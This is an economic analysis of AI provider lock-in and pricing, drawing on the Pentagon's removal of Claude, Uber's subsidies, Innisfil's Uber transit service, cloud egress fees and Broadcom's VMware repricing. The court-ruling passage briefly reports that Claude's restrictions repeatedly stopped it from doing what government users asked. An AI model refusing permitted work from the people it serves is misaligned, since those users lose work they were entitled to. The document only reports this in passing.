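The model covers only cases where the rival is cheap enough to stop the developer from keeping a customer at the high fee, so it cannot produce the jump in price that worries institutions. Lock-in appears in the model as withheld information instead. The model also assumes that competing AI models are about equally capable, which is often untrue when a new one comes out. The paper contains no estimate of k for a real company.

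### What a customer has to redo

The work of moving depends on what an institution has built.

| What ties the customer | What it must redo | What makes moving easier |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tests | Rewrite instructions and check the new answers | Tests that run automatically on any model |
| Agents and connectors | Rebuild automated tasks and their links to files and software | Shared standards for connecting models to tools |
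| Stored data | Move uploaded files, search indexes and past conversations | Keeping the originals elsewhere |
| Security approvals | Repeat the review for the new provider | Approving several models in advance |
| Cloud contracts | Find another use for money already committed | A cloud that sells rival models too |
| Staff habits | Retrain people | Chat windows that all look alike |

Many providers accept requests in the same format, and routing software can send each request to whichever model the customer prefers. An open-weight model offers more independence, since the customer can move the same model from one host to another without rewriting prompts. Different models still behave differently, so a careful customer has to test a replacement model.

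Suppose the support firm from the previous section, which pays $150,000 a year for AI, has 40 automated tasks. An engineer costing $600 a day needs three days to adapt and test each one, so switching providers costs $72,000. If the firm wants to recover that within two years, its current provider can charge up to $36,000 a year (24%) more than an equally good rival. If automatic tests cut the work to one day per task, that premium falls to 8%.

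The same firm would have accepted a bill 3.3 times as high before going back to using its own staff. Competition between AI companies protects it if one provider raises prices alone, but not if a chip shortage leads every provider to charge more.

Customers who stay with a provider also have to do some of the work of switching. Developers regularly withdraw old models, and a firm that has to retest its work on the new version anyway can try a competitor's model with little extra effort.

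### How often customers switch

Few public measurements exist. In its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported that 11% of the companies it surveyed had changed AI provider in the past year. Another 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had changed nothing.

A switching rate of 11% could mean that leaving is hard or that most customers are satisfied. Market shares changed much faster than that rate suggests. Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of companies' API use fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 32%. Much of the change must have come from new spending going to other providers, since a provider in a fast-growing market can lose half its share without losing many customers.

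Firms can also shift work between models within weeks, as the leading models' falling share in Ramp's data showed. But a firm that sends routine work to a cheaper model from the same provider has not left that provider.

Government buyers may be slower to switch providers. Greenstein's 1993 study of federal mainframe purchases in the 1970s, one of the few direct studies Klemperer lists, found that agencies tended to buy again from their existing supplier, even after allowing for other reasons to prefer it. Mainframes were much harder to replace than chatbots, but approval procedures still slow federal buyers down.

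### The Pentagon's forced switch

Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model cleared for classified military networks. It was the only one until early 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, and on 26 February Anthropic refused it. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the defence department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the dates of the dispute from the court record.

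| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 0 | Department orders removal |
| 2 September | 180 | Deadline passes |
| 10 September | 188 | About 90% of classified work moved |
| 5 October | 213 | BBC reports that use has stopped |

People disagreed from the start about how hard it would be for the Pentagon to replace Claude, which Palantir's Maven system used for intelligence analysis and targeting. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that swapping models was simple. Military staff described a harder process in a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026), which said Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven because its prompts and workflows relied on Anthropic's coding tool. Developers faced losing agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and one official said some staff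 had gone back to doing such searches by hand in Excel.

Another obstacle was certifying a replacement system, which Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, estimated could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff deliberately delayed, and the technology chief of one federal agency planned to wait in case the two sides settled. The Air Force Research Laboratory, however, told its contractors to find and remove Anthropic products by 1 September, according to a memo obtained by *Breaking Defense* and described by TechNews.

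The department finished about a month late, well inside Saunders's estimate. In Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Maven had moved months earlier and that its users preferred the newer ChatGPT. He also said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", whichever company made it. Belfiore (2026), *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, reported that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, later said the change had not disrupted operations. Both men had reasons to present the move as a success, and neither gave a cost.

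One official told Vincent that a 20-minute task with a personal Claude account would take four hours on government systems. The official said this was because the military's GenAI.mil platform lacks agents and API access, so the gap is weak evidence of how good Claude is compared with its replacements. But it shows that an approved alternative can do much less than the commercial version of the same technology.

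The legal position is still unsettled. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Weinger 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), finding it to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The Pentagon could still choose another supplier (Popular AI 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). It had also acted under a second law, and a separate court hears challenges under that law.

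The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also pointed to a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. Anthropic petitioned against the decision on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case.

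The law used in that case lets the department bar contractors from using Claude in their work for it, but doesn't obviously cover their other business. Still, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic entirely. That may be simpler for a company that can't easily separate its military work from the rest.

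The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was not about price, but it gives a useful upper estimate of how long switching AI providers takes. The Pentagon began with no approved alternative on its classified networks, and some of its staff resisted the change. It also had advantages that a town council lacks, including a large budget and competitors eager to replace Anthropic.

### Who can walk away

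Most of Anthropic's customers can leave more easily than Anthropic can leave its own suppliers. Many of its contracts let customers cut their use or cancel with little or no notice, according to Kahn. Customers' commitments to future spending rose from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September. Revenue grew faster, so the commitments fell from 2.8 months of revenue to 2.4, based on sales in the quarter ending on each date.

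Anthropic's computing commitments are mostly fixed, so it needs customers to keep buying, and a customer who can credibly threaten to leave has some power over the price. Losing one small customer would matter little to a company of Anthropic's size, but losing a large customer, or many small ones at once, would matter a great deal.

A customer that can cancel next month usually has no guarantee of next month's price. Anthropic has been trying to move businesses onto multi-year contracts with a noncancelable minimum spend, in exchange for cheaper tokens.

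Suppose a firm would spend $100,000 a year at list price and can get 20% off by committing to two years. With the commitment, it pays $160,000 in total. Without it, the firm would pay less than that only if the price of the same work fell by more than 40% in the second year. The cost of a given level of AI ability has fallen faster than that, so for a firm whose needs stay the same, the discount is worth less than it appears. A firm whose use is growing is in a better position, because it can easily reach a minimum set in dollars.

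### How many alternatives there are

Leaving one provider helps only if others are available. In late 2025, Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. By July 2026, Anthropic's run-rate revenue was nearly twice OpenAI's, although those totals include consumer subscriptions. Three strong sellers are enough for competition, as the federal renewals showed, but so few that a shortage or change of strategy at one affects every customer's options.

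The market is also concentrated further up the supply chain. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, put Amazon at 29% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13%. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's own chips supplied much of the rest. Anthropic made 82% of its cloud commitments to Amazon, Google's parent company, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. A customer that moves from Claude to Gemini may already have been paying Google, which hosts part of Claude and owns a stake in Anthropic.

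Chinese open-weight models are the main alternative outside this group. Few of Ramp's customers use them, but some well-known companies do. The Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the code editor Cursor in a report of 20 November 2026 (summarised in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, The Record, November 2026). The chairs accept that the models are cheap and easy to customise, but argue that relying on them is a security risk and that removing them later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

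The Pentagon's seven months suggest that a single organisation would not need "years", though thousands of companies, many without a list of the models they use, would take longer. The proposal points to a different risk, which is that a government can forbid the use of a model that a company has already downloaded. Nobody can raise the price of such a model, but a company that chose it to avoid price increases would have to pay to replace it if it were banned.

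### Why a predatory-pricing case would be hard

Competition law prohibits predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out its rivals and then charges more once they are gone. The US Supreme Court set the modern American test in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993). The European Court of Justice set its own test in *AKZO* (1991) and ruled in *France Télécom* (2009) that regulators need not prove that the seller could recover its losses.

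| What a case must show | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Market position | Monopoly power, or a dangerous probability of gaining it | Dominance, which courts presume at a share of about 50% |
| Price below average variable cost | Usually necessary | Presumed unlawful |
| Price above variable but below total cost | Normally lawful | Unlawful if part of a plan to eliminate a competitor |
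| Likely recovery of the losses | Required | Not required |

Variable cost is the cost that rises with each sale, so for an AI provider it is close to the cost of serving requests. The usual American predatory-pricing claim requires prices below variable cost, and Anthropic's accounts suggest it would fail against that company. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026, Kahn reports, which is about 15% of its revenue. OpenAI's estimated gross margin also implies prices above variable cost on average.

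The European test on total cost looks more promising against OpenAI, whose costs in 2025 were far higher than its revenue. A regulator would still have to prove that OpenAI is dominant. That is conceivable for consumer chatbots, given how many people use ChatGPT, but implausible for business customers, from whom Anthropic earns more. The regulator would also need evidence of a plan to eliminate a competitor. A company trying to grow would spend heavily on research and free users whether or not it had such a plan, and OpenAI's largest rival has grown faster than OpenAI has.

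Pricing below cost would be easier to prove in a case about one product. The one-dollar federal deals, for example, were below any measure of cost. But all three large developers made nearly the same offer, so it is hard to see which of them was excluding the others, or how OpenAI or Anthropic could recover its losses while Google kept its promotion going.

Smaller software companies have a better complaint. They buy tokens near list price, while OpenAI's own subscribers get far more use for the same money. European law treats an unfair gap between what a dominant supplier charges its competitors and what it charges its own customers as a separate offence, called a margin squeeze. The US Supreme Court largely ruled out such claims in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009). Even in Europe, a software company that can buy from Anthropic or Google instead would struggle to show that OpenAI is dominant.

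Cases about below-cost pricing are also slow. The European Commission fined the chipmaker Qualcomm €242 million in 2019 for selling some chips below cost between 2009 and 2011, and the EU's General Court upheld most of the fine in 2024. On that timetable, a case about the 2025 federal deals would reach judgment in the late 2030s.

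## What does ride-hailing show about prices after the subsidy ends?

People who expect AI to get more expensive often cite Uber, which used investors' money to keep fares low for years, then raised them and became profitable. Lower driver pay, food delivery and advertising also helped end its losses. One Canadian town relied on Uber for its public transport, and its yearly bill nearly tripled between 2018 and 2024, although the price of an average trip barely changed.

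### How large was Uber's subsidy?

The best-known estimate, made by the transport consultant Hubert Horan in 2016, is that Uber's passengers had paid only 41% of what their trips cost. He divided Uber's revenue for the year to September 2015 ($1.4 billion) by its costs ($3.4 billion). But that revenue was mostly Uber's own cut of the fares, and neither number includes the drivers' share, which passengers also paid. If Uber kept a fifth of each fare, passengers paid about $7 billion for a service that cost $9 billion.

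| What the estimate counts | Passengers paid | Cost | Share covered | Fare rise needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's cut only | $1.4 billion | $3.4 billion | 41% | 143% |
| The whole fare, if Uber kept a fifth | $7 billion | $9 billion | 78% | 29% |

The gap is $2 billion in both rows, but the second gives a better idea of how far fares had to rise. Both rows include the cost of entering new cities and running the head office, so neither shows whether a typical trip lost money.

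By the end of 2022, Uber had accumulated losses of about $33 billion, only part of which came from cheap rides. Its net loss in 2022 was $9.1 billion, according to Malay Mail (2024), but its operating loss was only $1.8 billion. Most of the difference came from a fall in the value of its stakes in other companies.

Uber's fares were already rising when it listed on the stock market in May 2019. Rakuten Intelligence, a firm that analysed customers' receipts, found that the average US ride-hailing fare rose 92% between January 2018 and July 2021, while consumer prices rose about 10%. The last months of that period exaggerate the trend, because many drivers had stopped working during the pandemic and Uber was paying bonuses to get them back.

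In *Uber Has Higher Prices and Worse Service Than the Taxi Industry Had* (July 2022), Horan compared Uber unfavourably with the taxis of ten years earlier and called the company "hopelessly uneconomic". Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023.

### How Uber became profitable

Uber made an operating profit of $1.1 billion in 2023, according to City A.M.'s *Uber reports first ever full-year operating profit*. Uber reported an operating profit of $1.8 billion for the last three months of 2025 alone. The trips in the table include food deliveries.

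| Period | Trips | Operating result | Result per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 7.6 billion | −$1.8 billion | −24 cents |
| 2023 | 9.4 billion | $1.1 billion | 12 cents |
| October–December 2025 | 3.8 billion | $1.8 billion | 47 cents |

Uber's average customer payment in 2023 was $14.67, and the change from loss to profit was worth about 2.5% of that. A small rise in fares, a small cut in drivers' share, or spreading head-office costs over nearly a quarter more trips could have produced the change. Uber's totals don't separate these causes, but there is some evidence for each.

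The evidence on drivers comes mainly from Britain. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2025) analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, passengers paid more per trip, but drivers' hourly income fell from over £22 to just over £19, adjusted for inflation and before the cost of running a car. Uber also took a larger percentage of the fare on expensive trips. Len Sherman of Columbia University found higher fares and lower driver pay in the US too, according to GOOD.

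Passengers and drivers may not know how Uber splits a fare. A reporter for Mission Local (2021), a San Francisco news site, paid $15.79 for a six-mile ride. The driver's app showed a price of $12.50 and an Uber commission of 44 cents, but Uber had apparently kept $3.73.

Newer businesses account for much of Uber's recent growth. The company's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026) reports deliveries worth more than $100 billion a year, nearly half of customer spending through its apps. Its advertising revenue was running at over $2 billion a year. If most of that is profit, advertising supplies about a quarter of Uber's operating profit. Uber described the price of its standard ride, UberX, as stable, and expected lower insurance costs to help keep it that way.

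Uber's investors have begun to get money back. In February 2024 the company announced that it would buy back up to $7 billion of its own shares (Fortune, 2024), equal to about a fifth of its accumulated losses.

### Innisfil's Uber trips

Innisfil, a town of about 40,000 people north of Toronto, had no bus service when its council looked for one in the 2010s. In 2017 the council expected one bus to cost C$270,000 a year and two to cost C$610,000, according to International Business Times' *Canadian town decides Uber is much cheaper than paying for a bus*. It chose Uber because it expected subsidised trips to cost C$100,000 for a first stage and C$125,000 for a second.

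The service, Innisfil Transit, began in May 2017. Residents paid a flat $3 to $5 to travel to or from popular places such as the town hall, and the town paid the rest of the fare. On other trips they got $5 off.

Most of the figures below come from the Town of Innisfil's *10-Year Transit Master Plan* (2026). The 2018 cost comes from CityLab's *When a Town Takes Uber Instead of Public Transit*, and the 2019 row is calculated from the percentage changes in the plan.

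| Year | Trips | Cost to the town | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 85,900 | $640,000 | $7.45 |
| 2019 | about 102,000 | about $850,000 | about $8.30 |
| 2020 | 52,000 | $595,000 | $11.40 |
| 2021 | 63,000 | $732,000 | $11.60 |
| 2022 | 95,000 | $826,000 | $8.70 |
| 2023 | 133,000 | $1.4 million | $10.56 |
| 2024 | 173,000 | $1.8 million | $10.41 |

By 2018 Innisfil's Uber trips already cost more than two buses would have, but the town probably still got a good deal. Its consultants had expected two buses to carry about 37,000 passengers a year, which works out to a cost of $16.50 per passenger. The Uber service carried more than twice as many people, ran all night and reached the whole town. Sweet, Mitra and Benaroya (2021) estimated in *Innisfil Transit System Performance* that at most 37% of its trips would have suited the proposed buses' routes and hours.

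The forecast was wrong because it underestimated demand. A bus with empty seats can carry another passenger at almost no extra cost, but each new Uber trip usually needs another car and driver. Trips doubled between 2018 and 2024, which accounts for about two thirds of the growth in the town's bill. The rest came from a 40% rise in the town's cost per trip.

Little of that rise came from Uber's prices. Sweet and colleagues found that the town's cost per trip rose from under $6 to about $11 between May 2017 and February 2020, while the total fare rose by only about a dollar. The town paid a growing share of each fare because riders increasingly travelled to the places with flat fares. In 2024 the average trip cost $16.54 in total, slightly less than the 2017–2020 average of $16.82, even though consumer prices had risen considerably.

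A flat fare hid the real cost from riders, much as Copilot's old request limits hid the cost of long coding sessions. By 2024, a trip to or from the commuter station at Barrie South cost the rider about $6 and the town about $17, according to InnisfilToday, a local news site. The transit plan mentions anecdotal reports of riders booking two trips, with a stop at a flat-fare location, to save money, although this cost the town more.

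### How the town responded

In April 2019 the town raised the flat fares by $1, cut the discount on other trips from $5 to $4, and limited each resident to 30 subsidised trips a month. Residents could apply for more if they showed a need. In *Uber Was Supposed To Be Our Public Transit*, Bliss (2019) interviewed a 20-year-old daycare worker who didn't drive and had relied on the service to reach her college placements. A monthly limit mostly affects people like her, who have no other way to travel.

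The limit didn't make the cost predictable. After the pandemic, the town overspent its budget by 51% in 2023 and by 50% in 2024. Paying per trip did help in 2020, when ridership halved and the bill fell by 30%. A bus contract would have cost about the same despite the drop in ridership.

The town also had little control over the product. Now Toronto reported that Innisfil couldn't change Uber's limit of two passengers per shared ride, so families had trouble travelling together. According to the transit plan, Uber sometimes charged less for an ordinary private ride than for the same journey as a shared Innisfil Transit ride. The town hadn't known this. Uber explained that the two services used different pricing algorithms and that the town's was older.

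On 1 July 2026 the Town of Innisfil dropped its flat fares. It now charges a single rider at least $3.25, pays up to $10 of the remaining fare, and allows 50 trips a month. The change helps people making short local trips and costs commuters more.

| Example trip | Rider paid before | Town paid before | Rider pays now | Town pays now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11.70, between two ordinary addresses | $7.70 | $4.00 | $3.25 | $8.45 |
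| $23, to Barrie South station | $6.20 | $16.80 | $13.00 | $10.00 |

These terms also shift the risk of higher prices to the rider. If Uber raises the fare for the station trip to $28, the rider pays the extra $5. The town still pays more if people take more trips.

The clearest case of a promotion ending came on 30 June, when Uber withdrew a discount of up to 90% for teenagers. The town said the decision was outside its control. The next morning it replaced the discount with its own publicly funded pilot, which subsidised up to 10 trips a month for each teenager.

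Innisfil now plans to introduce buses where demand is highest. Its consultants estimated that a weekday bus between Barrie South and Alcona, the town's largest settlement, would have cost $186,733 in 2024, compared with $261,766 for the Uber trips it could replace. On those figures, the bus is cheaper as long as demand stays above 71% of its 2024 level. By 2035 the town expects to run several routes through a contractor and keep Uber for rural areas and nights. It can buy bus services from private operators or neighbouring agencies, so it still has alternatives after depending on Uber for nine years.

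### Two American comparisons

Pinellas County, Florida, used Uber to bring more people to its buses. Since 2015 it has subsidised Uber trips to and from 26 bus stops, according to Weigl, Sperling and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainability, Scalability and Resiliency of the Town of Innisfil Mobility-on-Demand Experiment*. If Uber became too expensive, the county could end the subsidy and still have its bus network, though some passengers would lose their ride to the stop.

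Wilson, North Carolina, went further than Pinellas or Innisfil. In September 2020 it replaced its fixed bus routes with shared vans run through Via, another ride-hailing company, at $1.50 a trip. If Via raised its prices sharply, Wilson would have to pay them, find another operator or rebuild its bus service.

### What happened to taxis and public transport

Ride-hailing hurt taxi owners most. New York limits the number of yellow cabs by requiring each to have a permit called a medallion. Medallions sold for more than $1 million in 2014 and less than $200,000 by 2019, although reckless lending had also inflated the earlier price. Berger, Chen and Frey (2018), in *Drivers of disruption?*, found that taxi drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10% in American cities after Uber arrived, but the number of taxi jobs did not fall.

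Studies disagree about whether ride-hailing reduces public transport use. *Is Uber a substitute or complement for public transit?* (Hall, Palsson and Price, 2018) found that Uber raised ridership at the average American agency by about 5% after two years, perhaps because it helped people reach stations. *Understanding the Recent Transit Ridership Decline in Major US Cities* (Graehler, Mucci and Erhardt, 2019) found that bus ridership fell by a further 1.7% for each year that ride-hailing companies operated in a city, which would add up to about 10% after six years. Both effects could be real, because the first study covers a larger and more varied group of agencies while the second focuses on big cities.

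CityLab, quoted in iPhone in Canada's *Innisfil, Ontario’s Subsidized Uber Service Sees Price Hike, Discount Reduction*, argued that some officials used ride-hailing as a "bad-faith justification" for cutting buses. Namberger (2024), in *Uber in Exurbia*, argues that partnerships like Innisfil's can't solve the low density and car dependence that lead towns to try them.

When Uber's fares rose, the taxi trade did not return to its former size. Many owners had gone bankrupt, and passengers were used to the app. Since 2022, some of New York's yellow cab drivers have gotten customers through Uber, the company that displaced them. It is harder to say whether buses recovered, because the pandemic cut ridership just as Uber's fares were rising.

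### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Uber and the AI developers both sold services for less than their total costs, and investors covered the difference. In 2015 Uber spent about $2.43 for each dollar of its revenue, close to OpenAI's $2.60 in 2025. Counting the whole fare, including the driver's share, Uber spent only about $1.29 for each dollar passengers paid, so OpenAI's loss per customer dollar was much larger. But much of OpenAI's spending went on research and training, whereas most of the cost of a ride is the driver's time and the car, which every trip requires.

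Ride-hailing and AI companies can close the gap between price and cost in different ways. Suppose a ride and an AI task each cost $10 to provide and sell for $7. A driver's hour doesn't get much cheaper, so the ride-hailing company has to raise the price by 43% or pay the driver less. If the cost of the AI task falls to a fifth in a year, as it has for some kinds of work, the provider makes $5 on it at the old price. Driverless cars could eventually bring similar savings to ride-hailing, but Uber put them at 0.1% of rideshare trips worldwide in early 2026.

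AI developers also can't raise their margins by paying their main suppliers less, as Uber can with its drivers. Those suppliers are chipmakers and cloud companies, which have far more bargaining power than individual drivers. A developer that needs a higher margin and can't make its service more efficient therefore has to get the money from its customers.

Competition limits how much a company can charge its customers after the subsidy ends. A ride-hailing company needs enough drivers near each passenger, so a rival has to build its business city by city. Uber said its 20 largest American cities brought in 30% of its US bookings but only 25% of its US profits, which means each dollar of bookings elsewhere in the country was about 29% more profitable. Weaker competition in smaller places is one likely reason. An AI provider can serve a small town from the same data centre as a big city, and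 the town can choose among the same companies. The price of AI depends more on how many strong developers there are worldwide, and whether they have enough chips, than on local competition.

AI customers can learn more from Innisfil's experience than from Uber's fares. The town's bill grew mainly because people used the service more and flat fares hid what each trip cost. An office's bill can grow the same way if it gives everyone an AI agent, even while token prices fall. Innisfil also depended on software whose rules and prices it couldn't inspect, as most buyers of commercial AI do.

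## What do cloud computing and business software show about repricing?

Cloud computing, which means renting servers and storage over the internet, is the usual counter-example to Uber. One of its largest sellers, Amazon Web Services, has cut prices dozens of times since 2006 and earns high profits. Business software is a worse precedent. After the chipmaker Broadcom bought VMware, whose software many institutions use to run their own servers, some customers faced bills ten times as high.

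### Twenty years of cloud prices

AWS charged 15 cents per gigabyte a month when it began selling storage in 2006, and it cut that price by 80% over the next decade. That is about 15% a year, far slower than the recent fall in the cost of a given level of AI ability. AWS lowered other prices too. Mangalindan (2014) counted 44 cuts by July 2014, and The Register's *Google?* (2014) counted 46 by December.

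AWS said it was passing on its own savings, and its UK head told The Register that none of the cuts was a response to rivals. That is hard to believe of the 42nd cut, which came a day after Google announced large cuts, according to AIwire's *AWS Counters Google With Its Own Price Cuts* (2014). Cheaper hardware made the cuts affordable, and competition gave AWS a reason to pass the savings on.

The best evidence on profits comes from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigated the cloud market between 2023 and 2025. The CMA's *Appendix E* compares AWS's annual return on the money invested in it with the 10% to 14% that investors would have required. AWS consistently beat that range for ten years, so investors weren't subsidizing its low prices. Google's cloud business, however, lost money at first.

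| Operating result | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $14 billion | $19 billion | $23 billion | $25 billion | $40 billion |
| Google Cloud | −$6 billion | −$3 billion | −$3 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion |

Google's advertising business covered those early losses, much as Meta's can cover the cost of its AI models. Google Cloud then became profitable without a sharp, general price increase. Its revenue grew about 2.5-fold between 2020 and 2023, and in 2023 Google began spreading the cost of its servers over six years instead of four, which lowered the yearly expense. Google did raise some storage charges by 50% in October 2022.

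AWS has since become more profitable. In the third quarter of 2026, it made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46 billion, a margin of 39%, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Anthropic made a small operating loss in the same quarter.

The price cuts became less regular as the business matured. AWS's standard storage price fell to 2.3 cents at the end of 2016 and was still at that level in 2025, although disks had become cheaper. The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) found that some cloud prices had risen in recent years while others had fallen, and that AWS and Microsoft had market power. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% above the competitive level, British customers would pay about £500 million more a year.

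### Why cloud bills kept growing

British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. Their spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020, so it almost tripled in four years. Prices didn't triple, so most of the growth must have come from greater use. Some of the new spending replaced the cost of customers' own servers, so a bigger cloud bill didn't always mean a bigger technology budget.

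Some of the fall in cloud prices was available only to customers who made a commitment. Silicon UK reported AWS's example of a small website that cost $876 a year to run in 2006 and $250 after the price cuts of early 2012. The ordinary hourly rate fell from 10 cents to 8, which alone would have cut the bill to $701. The other $451 of the saving came from reserving the server in advance. Fortune (2016) describes the same system, in which customers who sign up for one or three years get a lower hourly rate.

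Larger customers negotiate similar discounts by promising a total amount of spending. Suppose a firm has promised AWS $1 million a year, and a rival would do $200,000 of that work for $150,000. If the firm moves the work, it pays the rival $150,000 and still owes AWS the full million. *Cloud services market study final report*, by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, concluded that the structure of these discounts can encourage customers to use a single provider. The CMA accepted that the discounts influence where customers place their work but decided that they did not harm competition, because rivals could profitably match them. Rivals may be able to do so when a contract comes up for renewal, but that doesn't help the firm in the example halfway through its term.

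Cloud companies also charge customers egress fees to move data out. AWS's list price has ranged from 9 cents per gigabyte for small volumes to 5 cents for very large ones. At those prices, taking everything out costs about as much as two to four months of storage. This is an annoyance for a firm that leaves once, but a bigger problem for a firm that runs work on two clouds, because that firm pays again whenever data moves between them.

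The CMA found that egress fees most affect small customers and those with a lot of stored data. The effect of the fees is hard to isolate because customers also face other barriers, and the CMA's *Appendix O* suggests that this is why some customers don't single out the fees. Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, and staff trained on one can't easily transfer their skills to another. Fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider each year, compared with the 11% of companies that told Menlo Ventures they had changed AI provider.

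### Dropbox and 37signals

A few well-known companies have moved work from the cloud back to their own machines. Dropbox, which stores files for hundreds of millions of people, spent about two and a half years building its own storage system and had moved roughly 90% of its users' data off AWS by early 2016. According to its 2018 stock-market filing, the move saved a net $39.5 million in 2016. Dropbox paid outside data-centre companies $92.5 million less than the year before, but spent $53 million more on its own facilities and equipment. It saved a further $35.1 million in 2017.

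37signals, a small software company that makes the project-management tool Basecamp, published its figures on its blog. It spent $3.2 million on the cloud in 2022, bought about $700,000 of servers, and moved seven applications off the cloud in around six months. By 2024 its annual cloud bill was $1.3 million. It then spent about $1.5 million on storage hardware to replace most of what remained, and AWS waived roughly $250,000 in egress fees.

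Both companies had unusual advantages. Storage was Dropbox's product, and the amount it needed was large and fairly predictable. 37signals already rented data-centre space and had a team that knew how to run servers, so it didn't hire anyone for the move. With the cost of the first batch of servers spread over five years, it saved $1.76 million a year, or 55% of its original cloud bill. A firm that cut its bill by the same share but had to hire two engineers, at a combined $300,000 a year, would save money only if its original bill were above about $545,000 a year.

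Most firms stay in the public cloud, although many talk about leaving. In a 2024 survey by the bank Barclays, 83% of chief information officers planned to bring some work back from the public cloud. The research firm IDC found that only 8% to 9% planned to bring everything back. AWS's sales grew by 39.3% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, its fastest growth in nearly five years according to Amazon (2026). Spending by AI developers explains part of that growth, which makes it weaker evidence that ordinary firms are staying.

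Nobody seems to have measured how much server expertise firms kept after moving to the cloud, but the available evidence suggests that it is scarce. Even among data-centre operators, just over half of those in the Uptime Institute's 2022 survey had trouble finding qualified staff. 37signals was able to leave the cloud quickly because it had kept its staff. A company that replaced its server team with cloud specialists ten years ago would be more like the support firm that has to rehire seven people, except that the people it needs are harder to find.

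### What Broadcom did with VMware

Large organisations that kept their own data centres usually kept staff who could run them, but many of those staff depended on VMware. Its software divides one physical server into many virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer.

Broadcom completed its $61 billion takeover of VMware in November 2023. Within three weeks it stopped selling perpetual licences, which customers buy once and can use indefinitely, and it soon offered only subscriptions to a few large bundles of products. It also stopped renewing support for the old licences, so customers could keep using what they had bought, but without updates or help. A phone company or a hospital can't realistically do that for long.

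Broadcom's executives considered the complaints unwarranted (Harding, 2024, *Broadcom execs say VMware price, subscription complaints are unwarranted*). They had a point, since Broadcom had halved the list price of its largest bundle to about $350 a year per processor core. But many customers had never bought the whole bundle. For example, a company that owned its licences outright and paid $40,000 a year for support on 1,000 cores would pay $350,000 a year for the bundle, nearly nine times as much, and most of the extra money would go on products it didn't use.

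Customers' experiences varied widely as a result. Ars Technica's *300 percent price hikes push disgruntled VMware customers toward Broadcom rivals* (2024) reports a typical complaint. The largest reported increases come from customers who had a reason to publicise them, either because they were in court or because they were leaving.

| Customer | What it reported | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, US phone company | Proposed annual rise of 1,050% | Sued in August 2024, then settled |
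| Computershare, Australian share registry | Bill 10 to 15 times as high | Began moving 24,000 virtual machines to a rival, Nutanix |
| Beeks Group, British hosting company | Bill 10 times as high | Moved most of its 20,000 or more virtual machines to open-source software |
| Rijkswaterstaat, Dutch public works agency | Rise of about 85% | Won a court order for continued support while it leaves |
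| Tesco, British supermarket chain | Refusal of support for licences it already owned | Sued for at least £100 million in 2025 |

AT&T's is the best documented of these disputes. The company ran about 75,000 virtual machines on VMware and believed its contract let it renew support for its old licences. It asked a New York court to confirm that right and stop Broadcom from ending the support, according to a law firm's summary (Loeb, 2024). CIO Dive reports that the 1,050% figure appeared in an email to Broadcom's chief executive, which AT&T filed as evidence. The offer was for a five-year deal, according to TechSpot. The companies settled confidentially, so the price AT&T paid isn't public.

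UnitedHealthcare, an American health insurer, sued Broadcom in 2025 over a different product, the mainframe software that Broadcom acquired with CA Technologies in 2018. Loeb (2025) reports that the insurer was less than two weeks from losing access. UnitedHealthcare also accused Broadcom of "bullying tactics" over its VMware renewal. The case suggests that Broadcom ran VMware the way it normally runs software businesses it buys.

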